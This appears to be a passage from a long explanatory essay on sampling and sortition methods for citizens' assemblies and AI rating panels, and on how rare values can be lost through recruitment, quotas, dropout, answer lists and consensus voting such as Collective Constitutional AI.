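Organisers can decide how many people to recruit from each group as they go. They can interview a few people from every group, then recruit more from the groups where new values keep appearing. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies this problem mathematically. Its original application was finding rare events that could bring down an electricity network. Several sources each produce events at random, and the aim is to find as many different dangerous events as possible with a limited number of draws.

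Their rule, called Good-UCB, scores each source and draws next from the one with the highest score. Applied to interviews that each produce one main value, it has two parts:

1. *The estimated chance of something new.* Count the values heard exactly once across all groups that came from this group, and divide by the number of interviews in the group. Values heard only once suggest that others remain unheard.
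2. *A bonus for uncertainty.* Add C × √(ln(4t)/n), where n is the number of interviews in the group, t is the number of the coming interview and C is a constant that sets how much to explore.

Suppose organisers have interviewed 40 former prisoners and heard eight values only once, which gives an estimate of 8/40 = 0.20. They have also interviewed ten refugees and heard one value only once, which gives 0.10. With C = 0.5, the bonus is 0.18 for former prisoners and 0.36 for refugees. The scores are therefore 0.38 and 0.46, so the next participant should be a refugee. Former prisoners look more promising so far, but ten interviews with refugees are too few to be confident about the difference.

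Bubeck and colleagues also calculate how much time a good rule can save in a simplified case where each group has very many possible answers, all equally likely, and no answer appears in more than one group. Suppose interesting values make up 10% of the possible answers in one group and 2% in each of two others, and interviews continue until the chance of hearing a new interesting value is at most 1% in every group. Dividing interviews equally among the groups then takes almost twice as long as the best possible strategy, and Good-UCB approaches that best strategy as the number of possible answers grows. Equal division does as well as the best strategy only if interesting values make up the same share of possible answers in every group.

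The rule would mistakenly direct further interviews to a group that produces many jokes, misunderstandings or odd word choices, because these also appear only once. Organisers should check the values heard once before using them to decide whom to recruit next.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) applies similar ideas to choosing annotators. The method starts with ratings from a language model and uses a limited number of human ratings to correct them. After an initial random batch of human ratings, a second program identifies the demographic groups whose ratings the language model predicts worst, and the researchers collect more ratings from those groups. Ratings from people aged 50 and over were the hardest for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to predict. The method raised the average number of ratings collected from this group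 from 9.2 to 12.2 in a politeness test and from 21.6 to 25.8 in an offensiveness test.

The extra ratings improved the estimates for older people but increased the average error across age groups. On politeness, the error for people aged 50 and over fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, while the average error rose from 6.4 to 7.1. On offensiveness, the error for older people fell only from 5.6 to 5.2 points, and the average rose from 3.9 to 6.0. This is the same trade-off as in the sample of 60 and 240, but with a smaller benefit. As in the earlier experiments with ratings, a value held by 1% of a group would barely affect the results, so the method does not particularly favor finding it.

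In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) choose annotators by their previous work instead of by age or gender, noting that demographic traits alone don't capture differences of opinion. One of their rules is to pick the available annotator who has most often chosen the label that is rarest so far. Another is to pick the available annotator whose earlier ratings and rated texts are least similar to those of the others.

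The second rule had a clear effect on DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety, where each conversation had about 73 ratings to choose from. Van der Meer and colleagues trained a model to predict the spread of ratings and measured its error on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. For the tenth of annotators whom the model predicted worst, the error fell from 0.45 with random selection to 0.37, but the error for the overall spread of ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.14. On a set of social media comments with about three ratings each, the choice of rule made almost no difference because there were so few annotators to choose from. Selecting for unusual views therefore requires a large and varied annotator pool.

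### When the extra participants are the wrong ones

All these methods assume that the value is more common in a group organisers can identify. If that assumption is wrong, a sample drawn only from the group can easily miss everyone who holds the value. The 29 group members in the first example had a 95% chance of including a holder because 10% of the group held the value. If only 5% do, the chance falls to 77%. If the value is no more common in the group than elsewhere, it falls to 25%. The sample of 60 and 240 would still have a 95% chance even then. This is a strong reason to keep a large general sample alongside the oversampled group.

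Some experiences that shape people's values have no recognised name and are not covered by any survey. For example, someone who translated for their parents at government offices as a child may have learned to distrust kindness from officials. Organisers are unlikely to screen for that experience, and quotas based on standard characteristics would not capture it, so only the general sample gives such a person a chance of being included.

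Old data can also lead researchers to overestimate the benefit of oversampling. Kalton and Chen report that in 1990, 61% of Black Americans lived in blocks where at least 60% of residents were Black, but by 2010 the share had fallen to 47%. The largest possible reduction in variance from oversampling blocks fell from 53% to 44%, although changes in the census questions and block boundaries may explain part of the decline.

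Organisers may also find the right group but recruit only the members who are easiest to reach, a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose half the group are in touch with a charity, and only 2% of them hold the value because the charity has already solved the problem that led people to hold it. Among the other half, 18% hold it, so the average is still 10%. If organisers recruit all 60 group members through the charity, the chance that at least one holds the value is 70%, not the 99.8% they would calculate from the average. Weighting cannot correct this, because people not in touch with the charity had no chance of selection.

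Using a second recruitment method greatly raises the chance of including a holder, even if it reaches fewer people for the same money. If organisers find 30 participants through the charity and 30 by screening the general population, the chance rises from 70% to about 98%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the 30 people found by screening, who would give a 96% chance on their own.

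## Setting quotas and drawing the panel by lot

Screening and referrals can bring former prisoners or refugees into the pool, but most people in a pool never get a seat. Volunteers give their age, gender, education and other characteristics when they reply to the invitation, and a computer program then draws people from the pool at random to form a panel that meets every quota. According to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), organisers usually set each quota close to the group's share of the population, so a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. Organisers should settle the quotas before they see who has volunteered, so that they can't adjust the quotas to favour people they like.

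Organisers sometimes have to choose towns before they can invite people. This happens in Germany, where municipalities hold the population registers. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops methods for choosing the towns and tests them on data from the German Citizens' Assembly on Nutrition. Contacting fewer towns saves work, but nobody in the other towns can volunteer. A value concentrated in a few places, such as the towns around a closed mine, may therefore be missing from the pool of volunteers.

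### Correcting for unequal acceptance

Some kinds of people volunteer more readily than others, so the pool rarely matches the population. In 2020, Flanigan and colleagues worked out a correction. If q is the chance that an invited person volunteers, each volunteer's chance of a seat should be proportional to 1/q. For a panel of k members,

chance of a seat = k × (1/q) / (the sum of 1/q over everyone in the pool)

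As in the earlier example, a volunteer from a group that accepts half as often gets twice the chance of a seat. The sum comes out close to the number of people invited, because each of them adds 1/q with a chance of q, which is 1 on average. For Climate Assembly UK, with about 60,000 people invited and 110 seats, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of volunteering | Chance of a seat for a volunteer | Chance of a seat for an invited person |
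|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 23.5% | 0.18% |
| 2.9% | 6.3% | 0.18% |
| 8.8% | 2.1% | 0.18% |

Estimating q is the hard part because organisers know who volunteered but not who ignored the invitation. If many volunteers have degrees, the reason may be that many people have degrees or that graduates are more likely to volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing the volunteers with 1,915 people from the European Social Survey, whom they used to represent the public.

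Their model calculates q, a person's probability of volunteering, by multiplying a base rate for general willingness by a factor for each of the person's characteristics. The base rate was estimated at 8.8%, and no factor can exceed 1, so 8.8% is the highest possible q. Someone with a factor of 0.5 for age, 0.6 for education and 1 for everything else would have a q of 8.8% × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 2.6%. In the estimates, highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer than others. The lowest q for anyone in the pool was 0.78%.

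In the simulation described earlier, the correction gave everyone a similar chance of reaching the panel. The method then in use, a program from the British non-profit Sortition Foundation, filled seats one by one. It gave some people less than half an equal chance and others up to 1.3 times an equal chance. It lowered the chances too much for people with several characteristics that make volunteering more likely.

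The correction uses only characteristics recorded on the registration form. If people who hold a value often decline because they have little education, the correction will raise the selection chances of those who do volunteer. If they decline because official letters frighten them, the form won't show this, and the program will give those who volunteer the same chance as anyone else of the same age and education.

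### What quotas protect and what they leave to chance

As noted earlier, quotas on women and on young people don't secure seats for young women. Suppose a panel of 40 must have exactly 20 women and exactly ten people under 30. This panel meets both quotas:

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 20 |
| Men | 10 | 10 |

If women were half of the under-30s in the population, a proportional panel would have five young women, but this one has none. Organisers can rarely set a quota for every combination of characteristics. Five characteristics gave 1,250 combinations in the earlier example, and there may be no data on how common the more complicated ones are.

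How often this happens in practice is less clear. In 2020, Flanigan and colleagues warned that selection programs might give every member of a combined group a very low chance of being selected. In 2021, Flanigan and colleagues found no reason to think that the Sortition Foundation's program, which they call LEGACY, excluded groups defined by only two characteristics, such as young women. The people it almost never chose had many characteristics that were too common in the pool.

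To show this, they divided each characteristic's share of the pool by its share of the seats, then multiplied the results for each person. If graduates make up 60% of the pool but only 30% of the seats, having a degree counts as 2. Someone with three characteristics that each count as 2 scores 8. The people with the highest scores consistently had some of the lowest chances of a seat. A retired academic who spent ten years in exile could easily be one of them, and the panel could miss what that person learned in those years because the pool had plenty of other retired graduates.

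Quotas can also raise or lower the chance of seating someone who holds a value nobody recorded, depending on which groups the holders belong to. In the earlier example, a pool of 400 contained two holders of a value, and a random draw of 100 had a 44% chance of seating at least one. Suppose 240 people in the pool have degrees and 160 do not, but the quotas give 30 seats to graduates and 70 to everyone else. If neither holder has a degree, the chance of seating at least one rises to 69%. If both have degrees, it falls to 23%.

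### Quotas on experience or attitude

Organisers can set quotas on people's opinions or experiences as well as on demographic characteristics. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. Such quotas preserve a known difference of opinion on the panel without relying on age or education as a rough guide to it.

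The pool may not contain enough people with a rare attitude to fill their quota. Climate Assembly UK had six or seven seats to fill with people unconcerned about climate change, but only four such people volunteered, so no selection program could have filled those seats. At the same rate of volunteering, organisers would have had to reach about 178,000 people, three times as many as they did, to have a 95% chance of finding seven.

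An experience is often easier to ask about than a value, but reserving seats for people with that experience doesn't guarantee that any of them will hold the value. If 10% of former prisoners hold a value, two seats for former prisoners give a 19% chance of including someone who holds it, and ten seats give a 65% chance. As with screening calls, some people will also prefer not to reveal a prison sentence.

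Others may tick a box that does not apply to them. Suppose two seats are reserved for people unconcerned about climate change, and only two such people volunteer, so both are certain of a seat. If a third person falsely claims to be unconcerned, and the program treats all three alike, that person's chance rises from perhaps 6% to 67%, while each honest volunteer's chance falls from 100% to 67%. Organisers can rarely verify an attitude the way they can verify someone's age.

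A quota on an attitude can secure a place for a value that a separate search has already found, but it cannot find one.

### LEXIMIN on a pool of eight

Usually, a vast number of possible panels meet every quota. The way a program chooses among them determines each volunteer's chance of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues' 2021 method, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance in the pool as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on.

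In a simple example, a two-person panel must have one woman and one man, and one person under 40 and one over 40. The pool contains two younger women (Ana and Bea), three older men (Carl, Dev and Emil), one older woman (Fay) and two younger men (Gus and Hal). Of the eight valid panels, six pair a younger woman with an older man and two pair Fay with a younger man.

1. *Raise the lowest chance.* Let p be the probability of a panel with a younger woman and an older man. The three older men share p, and the two younger men share 1 − p. The lowest chance is highest when p/3 = (1 − p)/2, so p is 60% and all five men have a 20% chance.
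2. *Raise the next lowest.* Ana and Bea share the 60%. Giving one of them 20% and the other 40% would not lower the minimum, but LEXIMIN gives them 30% each.
3. *Work out who is left.* Fay sits on every panel that includes a younger man, so she has a 40% chance.
4. *Find panels that produce these chances, and draw one.* The following list does so.

| Panel | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ana and Carl | 20% |
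| Ana and Dev | 10% |
| Bea and Dev | 10% |
| Bea and Emil | 20% |
| Fay and Gus | 20% |
| Fay and Hal | 20% |

Without quotas, everyone would have a 25% chance. The quotas make that impossible, and 20% is the best minimum available.

A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so the program uses *column generation*. It starts with a few panels and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel expected to improve fairness most, and repeats this until no new panel would help. A fairly short list is enough because fairness here depends only on each person's chance of selection, not on who sits with whom. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

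Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY on ten real pools. In one pool of 1,727 people competing for 110 seats, the lowest chance anyone had of being selected was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. An equal lottery would have given everyone a 6.4% chance. In the median pool, 46% of the volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than the least likely volunteer had under LEXIMIN. This matters for rare values because a value held by only one person in the pool is included only if that person is selected.

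LEXIMIN has a weakness, however. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that it raises low chances without limiting high ones, so people can sometimes make sure of a seat by misreporting their characteristics. Their alternative, Goldilocks, minimises a sum of two ratios:

(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance)

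Goldilocks penalises both very high and very low chances of selection. On most of the real pools tested, it raised the lowest chance and reduced the highest chance nearly as far as either could go, at the same time. But if only two people in the pool can fill a quota, it cannot do much to lower their chances, because any valid panel has to include them.

### Making every valid panel equally likely

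In the list for the pool of eight, Ana never serves with Emil, and Bea never serves with Carl. Both pairs would make valid panels, and they appear in other lists that give each person the same chance of selection as this one does. The program left them out only because it already had enough panels.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose making the draw as random as the quotas permit. They measure randomness by *entropy*, which is −Σ P × log P, where P is the probability of each possible panel. If the quotas are the only restriction, entropy is highest when all valid panels are equally likely. In principle, organisers could achieve this by drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a draw met them all. With real quotas, this would take hopelessly long.

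Their program, MaxEntropy, reaches the same result by counting. Three of the eight valid panels in the example include Ana, so it seats her with a probability of 3/8. If it seats her, it picks one of the three older men with equal probability. If it doesn't, five valid panels remain, three of which include Bea, so it seats Bea with a probability of 3/5. It continues this way through the pool, and each panel has a 1/8 chance of being drawn. When a pool has too many quotas to count every valid panel, the program counts using only some of the quotas and discards any draw that breaks the others.

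| | LEXIMIN | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each younger woman | 30% | 37.5% |
| Each older man | 20% | 25% |
| The older woman | 40% | 25% |
| Each younger man | 20% | 12.5% |

Maximum entropy gives every valid panel the same chance, but this can give people unequal chances. Gus and Hal do badly because each appears in only one valid panel. De Azevedo and Gölz offer a second version, FairMaxEntropy, for organisers who want fair individual chances. It takes each person's chance from LEXIMIN or Goldilocks and finds the most random lottery that produces those chances. Here it would give 10% to each of the six panels with a younger woman and 20% to each of Fay's two. Everyone would keep their LEXIMIN chance, and all eight panels would be possible.

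### Tests on 86 real selections

De Azevedo and Gölz tried these methods on 86 real selections, mostly from organisations in Britain, Canada and Australia. MaxEntropy produced a panel for 78 of them. The other eight had quotas on at least eight characteristics. They compared selection chances on the 47 selections that all the methods could handle, and diversity on 39. They measured diversity partly by counting the different combinations of characteristics on a panel, such as a rural woman over 65 with a degree, and converting the count to a common scale.

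| Method | Lowest chance in the pool, average | Lowest chance in the pool, median | Diversity of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| LEXIMIN | 8.0% | 5.2% | 0.82 |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.91 |

LEXIMIN gives the volunteers least likely to be selected a much better chance, but its panels are less varied. The lower variety comes from column generation rather than the pursuit of fairness, since FairMaxEntropy also scored 0.91 when it used LEXIMIN's selection probabilities.

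In another test, de Azevedo and Gölz removed one characteristic, such as age, from the quotas, drew panels using the rest, and checked how often a panel met the removed quotas anyway. They repeated this for every characteristic in every selection, 554 cases in all. In many cases, LEXIMIN and Goldilocks with column generation had no chance of meeting the removed quotas, because no panel on their short lists did. The maximum-entropy methods generally did better, particularly where the removed quotas were hard to meet by luck. Their chance is never zero if a suitable panel exists, although in some cases it was below one in 200,000.

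A value nobody has thought to list is like the removed characteristic, since the program draws the panel without data on it. But the test measured whether a whole characteristic fell within its range, not whether a rare value would be heard at least once. If 1% of people hold a value, a panel of 100 with no holders could easily count as close enough, as it did under the distance measure in the theorems on panel size.

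The way a short list links the people who hold a rare value matters more. Suppose two people in the pool hold the value and each has a 25% chance of a seat.

| How the program links them | At least one gets a seat | Both get a seat |
|---|---|---|
| They appear only on the same panels | 25% | 25% |
| Their chances are independent | 44% | 6% |
| They never appear on the same panel | 50% | 0% |

LEXIMIN with column generation could produce any of these results, and neither the organisers nor the volunteers would know which. Keeping the two holders on separate panels gives the best chance of hearing the value at all, so maximum entropy is not ideal for detection. But a program can be set to separate the holders only if its data identify them. Otherwise, the two might appear only together in the short list of panels, which almost halves the chance of hearing the value compared with independent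 draws. Maximum entropy makes such extreme links much less likely.

FairMaxEntropy with LEXIMIN's chances is therefore the best choice for rare values when it can run, because it protects a lone holder and avoids accidental links between the selection of several holders. De Azevedo and Gölz could run it on 48 of the 86 selections within their time limits, though they sometimes had to stop before the chances fully matched LEXIMIN's. When it can't run, organisers have to choose between a higher minimum chance and more variety. If they expect only one or two holders in the pool, the higher minimum probably matters more. Under pure MaxEntropy, the median lowest chance was 0.8%, and a lone holder with that chance would almost certainly miss out.

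### When proportionality owes a group no seat

The principle that a large enough group is entitled to seats can protect groups that nobody has named in advance. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, by Soroush Ebadian and Evi Micha, treats each person as a point in a space where people with similar characteristics are close together. In the simplest version, a person's distance from a panel is the distance to its nearest member.

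A panel of k people from a population of n fails the test if at least m × n/k people would all be closer to some other set of m representatives than to the actual panel. In a city of a million with a panel of 100, n/k is 10,000, so a group needs at least 10,000 people to be entitled to a representative of its own, and there must be someone they would all be closer to than to the panel.

Panels that meet this condition exactly don't always exist, so Ebadian and Micha guarantee a weaker version, in which no group of the required size could choose representatives who would cut every member's distance to less than a sixth of what it was. Their method grows a circle around every person at the same rate. When a circle contains enough people who don't yet belong to another (here 10,000), it closes and gets one seat, which one of those people fills. The method can also split a person between circles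 so that each has exactly the required number. Everyone has the same overall chance of selection.

Each circle is guaranteed a seat, but the values within it are not. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people in a circle hold a value, the seat goes to one of them about 10% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't ensure balance on any single characteristic, so an all-male panel can satisfy it. Ebadian and Micha suggest combining the guarantee with ordinary quotas by treating membership of each circle as a characteristic with a minimum of one seat. A program such as LEXIMIN can then draw the panel from a pool of volunteers, but only if the pool includes someone from each circle.

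Even in theory, proportionality does not protect values held by a smaller share of the population than one seat represents, which is 1% on a panel of 100 and 2.5% on a panel of 40. Organisers often set a group's quota by rounding its exact share of seats down for the minimum and up for the maximum. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population would be due half a seat on a panel of 100, so its quota would be zero to one. The panel could then include no one from the group, and could not include more than one member.

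A series of panels can lower the threshold. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* applies guarantees of this kind to successive panels as if they were one large panel. Five panels of 100 have 500 seats, so a group needs only 0.2% of the population to be due one. That helps if the panels deal with related questions or pass on what they hear. It does little for a group whose only seat is on a panel about an unrelated topic, such as former prisoners on a panel about parks.

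### When panel members drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some panel members withdraw or don't turn up. If each member has a 20% chance of dropping out, a single reserved seat will be empty one time in five. With two reserved seats, both will be empty about one time in 25 if the two people drop out independently. If both rely on a lift from the same charity worker, they may miss the meeting together, and the risk of two empty seats is closer to one in five.

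The people most likely to be missing from the pool are often also the most likely to drop out. Assos and colleagues found that in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, and people with less education or less permanent housing dropped out more often than others. An illness, a late change of shift or a childcare problem is harder to overcome with little money. If each member of a group has an independent 40% chance of dropping out, two reserved seats will both be empty 16% of the time, compared with 4% if the chance is 20%.

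Organisers usually choose *alternates* to replace panel members who drop out, but they have to choose them before they know who will be missing. Some select a duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day, while others make the original panel larger. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average.

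In simulations where the program knew the true dropout chances, a set of alternates half the size of the panel restored the quotas as well as choosing freely from the whole remaining pool would have. Results were less clear for the actual dropouts at three American assemblies. In two of them, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out worked best, probably because the dropout estimates based on past assemblies were poor.

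*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* addresses two weaknesses of that approach by allowing for wrong estimates and for people dropping out together, and by letting organisers limit how unequal the chances of selection become. It selects the panel itself, rather than alternates, so that the panel should still be balanced after the worst pattern of dropouts within a chosen margin of error. In tests on six Australian assemblies, planning for larger errors than occurred generally did more harm than planning for smaller ones. Removing the limits on unequal chances reduced the worst departure from a quota by 30 to 80% of that quota's maximum, so making the chances fairer can leave the panel much further from its quotas. The tests used only independent dropouts, so the method is untested for cases where people drop out together.

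Both methods of replacing people who drop out restore only the characteristics in the quotas. If a former prisoner drops out, the replacement may have the same age, gender and education but never have been in prison. Organisers who reserve a seat for someone with a particular experience therefore need an alternate who shares it, and should invite that alternate to the first day.

Quotas also need to allow for people who drop out or attend but stay silent. If 20% of participants drop out and half of those who attend disclose the value, each seat reserved for someone known to hold it has only a 40% chance of producing a statement of it. The panel then needs six such seats for a 95% chance that at least one person states the value. If everyone who attended spoke up, two would be enough.

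## Letting participants express the value

Reserving a seat for someone with a rare value also doesn't help if they are willing to speak but the process gives them no way to express it. A questionnaire may not list the value, the AI answers they compare may not differ on it, or a rule for combining opinions may remove it. If nobody can express a value, its disclosure rate is zero, so the probability of detecting it is zero at any sample size.

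### Lists of answers and open questions

A list of possible answers strongly affects what people say. Pew Research Center (2025) describes a survey that asked American voters which issue had mattered most in the 2008 presidential election. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% when people answered in their own words. Issues not on the list made up 43% of replies to the open question, but only 8% when people heard the list. If mentions of a rare value fell in the same proportion, organisers would need more than five times as many participants to hear it as often.

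Pew adds that researchers sometimes ask an open question in a small pilot and then turn the most common answers into a list. This is sensible for surveys that measure common views, but it discards rare values even when pilot participants mention them.

Ferrario and Stantcheva argue for open questions in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* because these neither suggest concerns people would not otherwise have had in mind nor leave out relevant ones. But many people skip them. On Pew's regular panel of US adults, nonresponse to open questions ranges from 3% to just over 50%, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. If half the people who hold a value skip the question, the value's disclosure rate cannot exceed 50%. Organisers who want both open answers and choices from a list should ask the open question first,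 so that the list doesn't influence the open answers.

### Testing the choices that AI raters get

Rating AI answers is like answering a closed question, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether those answers leave room for what people value. The team, based mainly at Meta, used two broad dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

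- *Traditional versus secular-rational values.* Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and authority. Secular-rational values emphasise reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
- *Survival versus self-expression values.* Survival values put economic and physical security first. Self-expression values give priority to individual autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

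For example, if someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent the two ends of a dimension and a balanced position. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the requests tested one of the two dimensions above.

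A choice scored 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, 0.5 if balanced, and 1 if secular-rational or self-expressive. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, people differed widely, and a substantial share fell into each of the four possible combinations.

The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, sampled 20 answers per request from each, and had another model, GPT-4o, compare every answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' averages were on the secular-rational and self-expressive side. But 59% of people were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

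The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which people picked 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. Most of these answers leaned towards self-expression, so including them would probably raise the figure. However, they also gave people a second answer of a kind already on offer, which made people more likely to choose that kind. Even with these choices included, many people in every country leaned towards survival values. The models were also less uniform in other languages, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

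Developers usually generate the answers in a set independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o produced four versions of the same friendly reply, each asking what was on the user's mind.

The models could give other answers but rarely did so by default. When the researchers asked one model to write a set of four answers representing diverse values, the averages rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

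### Why more raters cannot repair a set of similar answers

Suppose a rater prefers traditional answers, but all four answers in a set are secular. The rater still has to pick one, perhaps the shortest or the clearest, and that choice doesn't record the preference for traditional answers. Recruiting a thousand more raters with the same preference wouldn't solve the problem.

New sets can help only if some of them happen to include the value. In the earlier example of 10,000 ratings from 1,000 raters, a value that made a difference on 2% of answer pairs had an 84% chance of affecting at least one rating. If it makes a difference on only 0.02% of pairs, the chance falls to about 2%, and getting it back to 84% would take more than 900,000 ratings.

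Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when every rater holds the same value. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, and three collections of answers to those prompts. In each collection, GPT-4o picked the answers closest to one end of a dimension, as a perfectly consistent rater would. They trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often GPT-4o judged a trained model's answer to express the value better than the original model's. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

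| Value that the choices favoured | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

*Results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers*

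With independent answers from one model, even a unanimous preference for traditional values had no effect. Using 21 models helped only a little because their answers were so similar. Of the three collections, the diverse sets gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, model and training method.

This is strong evidence that the choice of answers limits what a model can learn from training, but weaker evidence that asking for diversity will uncover rare values. A model asked for diverse values will offer the most familiar alternatives. It might include a religious answer to grief, but is much less likely to include the view of a patient who doesn't want others to press hope on them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method on only two broad dimensions.

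They used it to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by paid annotators in the same five countries. When generating the standard prompts, they excluded health, politics and human rights, which are among the topics where the values of patients and refugees matter most. Annotators could raise such topics in their own prompts. They also explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons, where they could say that something was missing.

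In an earlier pilot, about 200 people in each country evaluated prepared answers and could describe a better one if none suited them. They also wrote their own answers to four more prompts. The researchers used the results mainly to decide which broad dimensions to study. A developer looking for rare values could instead offer a participant's unusual answer to later raters as one of the four choices.

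### A minority statement in Collective Constitutional AI

Participants can also write the options themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They planned to use the rules in *Constitutional AI*, a training method in which a model decides which of two answers better follows a written principle. Anthropic's staff had written the principles for its model, Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process that produced the public version.

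Suppose someone with a chronic illness wanted to propose that "the AI should not press hope on sick people who haven't asked for it". They could have taken part only if they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier account of the project, explains that pilots without this screening had attracted confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues expected little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the screening required much more than that, and someone isolated by illness may have had few recent conversations about anything.

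Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. This reduced repetition and nonsense, but anyone who got bored or tired might leave before they could propose anything. The average participant cast 34 votes.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators kept 275 and removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not fulfil. They would probably have kept the statement about hope. They might have removed a refugee's statement that no system should store the names of relatives, because it concerns what a company stores rather than how a model answers.

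Next came the votes. Polis divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one almost twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The project used statements that scored at least about 0.723, equivalent to 85% agreement in both groups. More than half of the 275 statements scored lower. The researchers chose this threshold so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list, and did not base it on a theory of how much agreement a principle needs.

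Multiplying the shares protects a large minority from being outvoted. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is only 0.57. But the method can't protect ten people in 1,000 who share a rare value, because they are counted within one of the two large groups. Suppose 80% of each group agree with the statement about hope, 19% pass because they have never thought about it, and 1% disagree. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the statement fails even though almost nobody objects. A rare value would need far more than a majority to pass, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

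Some statements about minorities did succeed. The organisers combined three about disability into a principle favouring answers that are accessible to disabled people and show understanding of them. But one of the organisers' own example statements, "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", is not among the final 75 principles. Voters may have found it easier to support access for disabled people than to put one set of needs ahead of others.

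Leaving out the statement about hope could also change how a model applies other principles. The final list favours answers that are friendly and promote good mental health. Without an exception for sick people who don't want encouragement, the model might press hope on them even more.

A principle that makes the list also needs relevant training prompts. One about sick people has little effect if none of the prompts involve illness. Anthropic used the same prompts for the public principles as for its own, and later called this a likely mistake because the prompts may not have been relevant to some of the public principles. Even so, the model trained on the public principles showed less social bias than the comparison model in all nine categories of a standard test. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest the disability principle may explain.

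The project published its data from before and after processing, so a researcher could still find a rejected statement. In that case, the process would have detected the value without giving it any influence on the model.

Anthropic has since used other methods, including a survey of Americans and in-depth interviews of 81,000 Claude users by an AI tool. An interviewer can ask people what they mean, which a vote on a short statement does not allow. But the interviews excluded people who don't use Claude, and summarising so many would probably require language models, which have the bias against minority opinions described earlier. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that such summaries also change with the order in which the model receives the contributions.

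### Interviews about experience

Many people find it easier to describe what happened to them than to state a principle. If an interviewer asks someone with a chronic illness what rules an AI system should follow, they might say that it should be kind. They might give a more specific answer when asked about a time when someone's help made things worse, such as a visitor who kept promising a recovery. The interviewer can then ask what the visitor should have done, and whether an AI system should do the same.

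*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning, and suggests that language models could help people turn personal stories into structured arguments. This might help someone whom others would otherwise ignore, but the model could easily replace an unusual concern with a familiar one. Organisers should therefore keep the original and use the new version only if the participant approves it.

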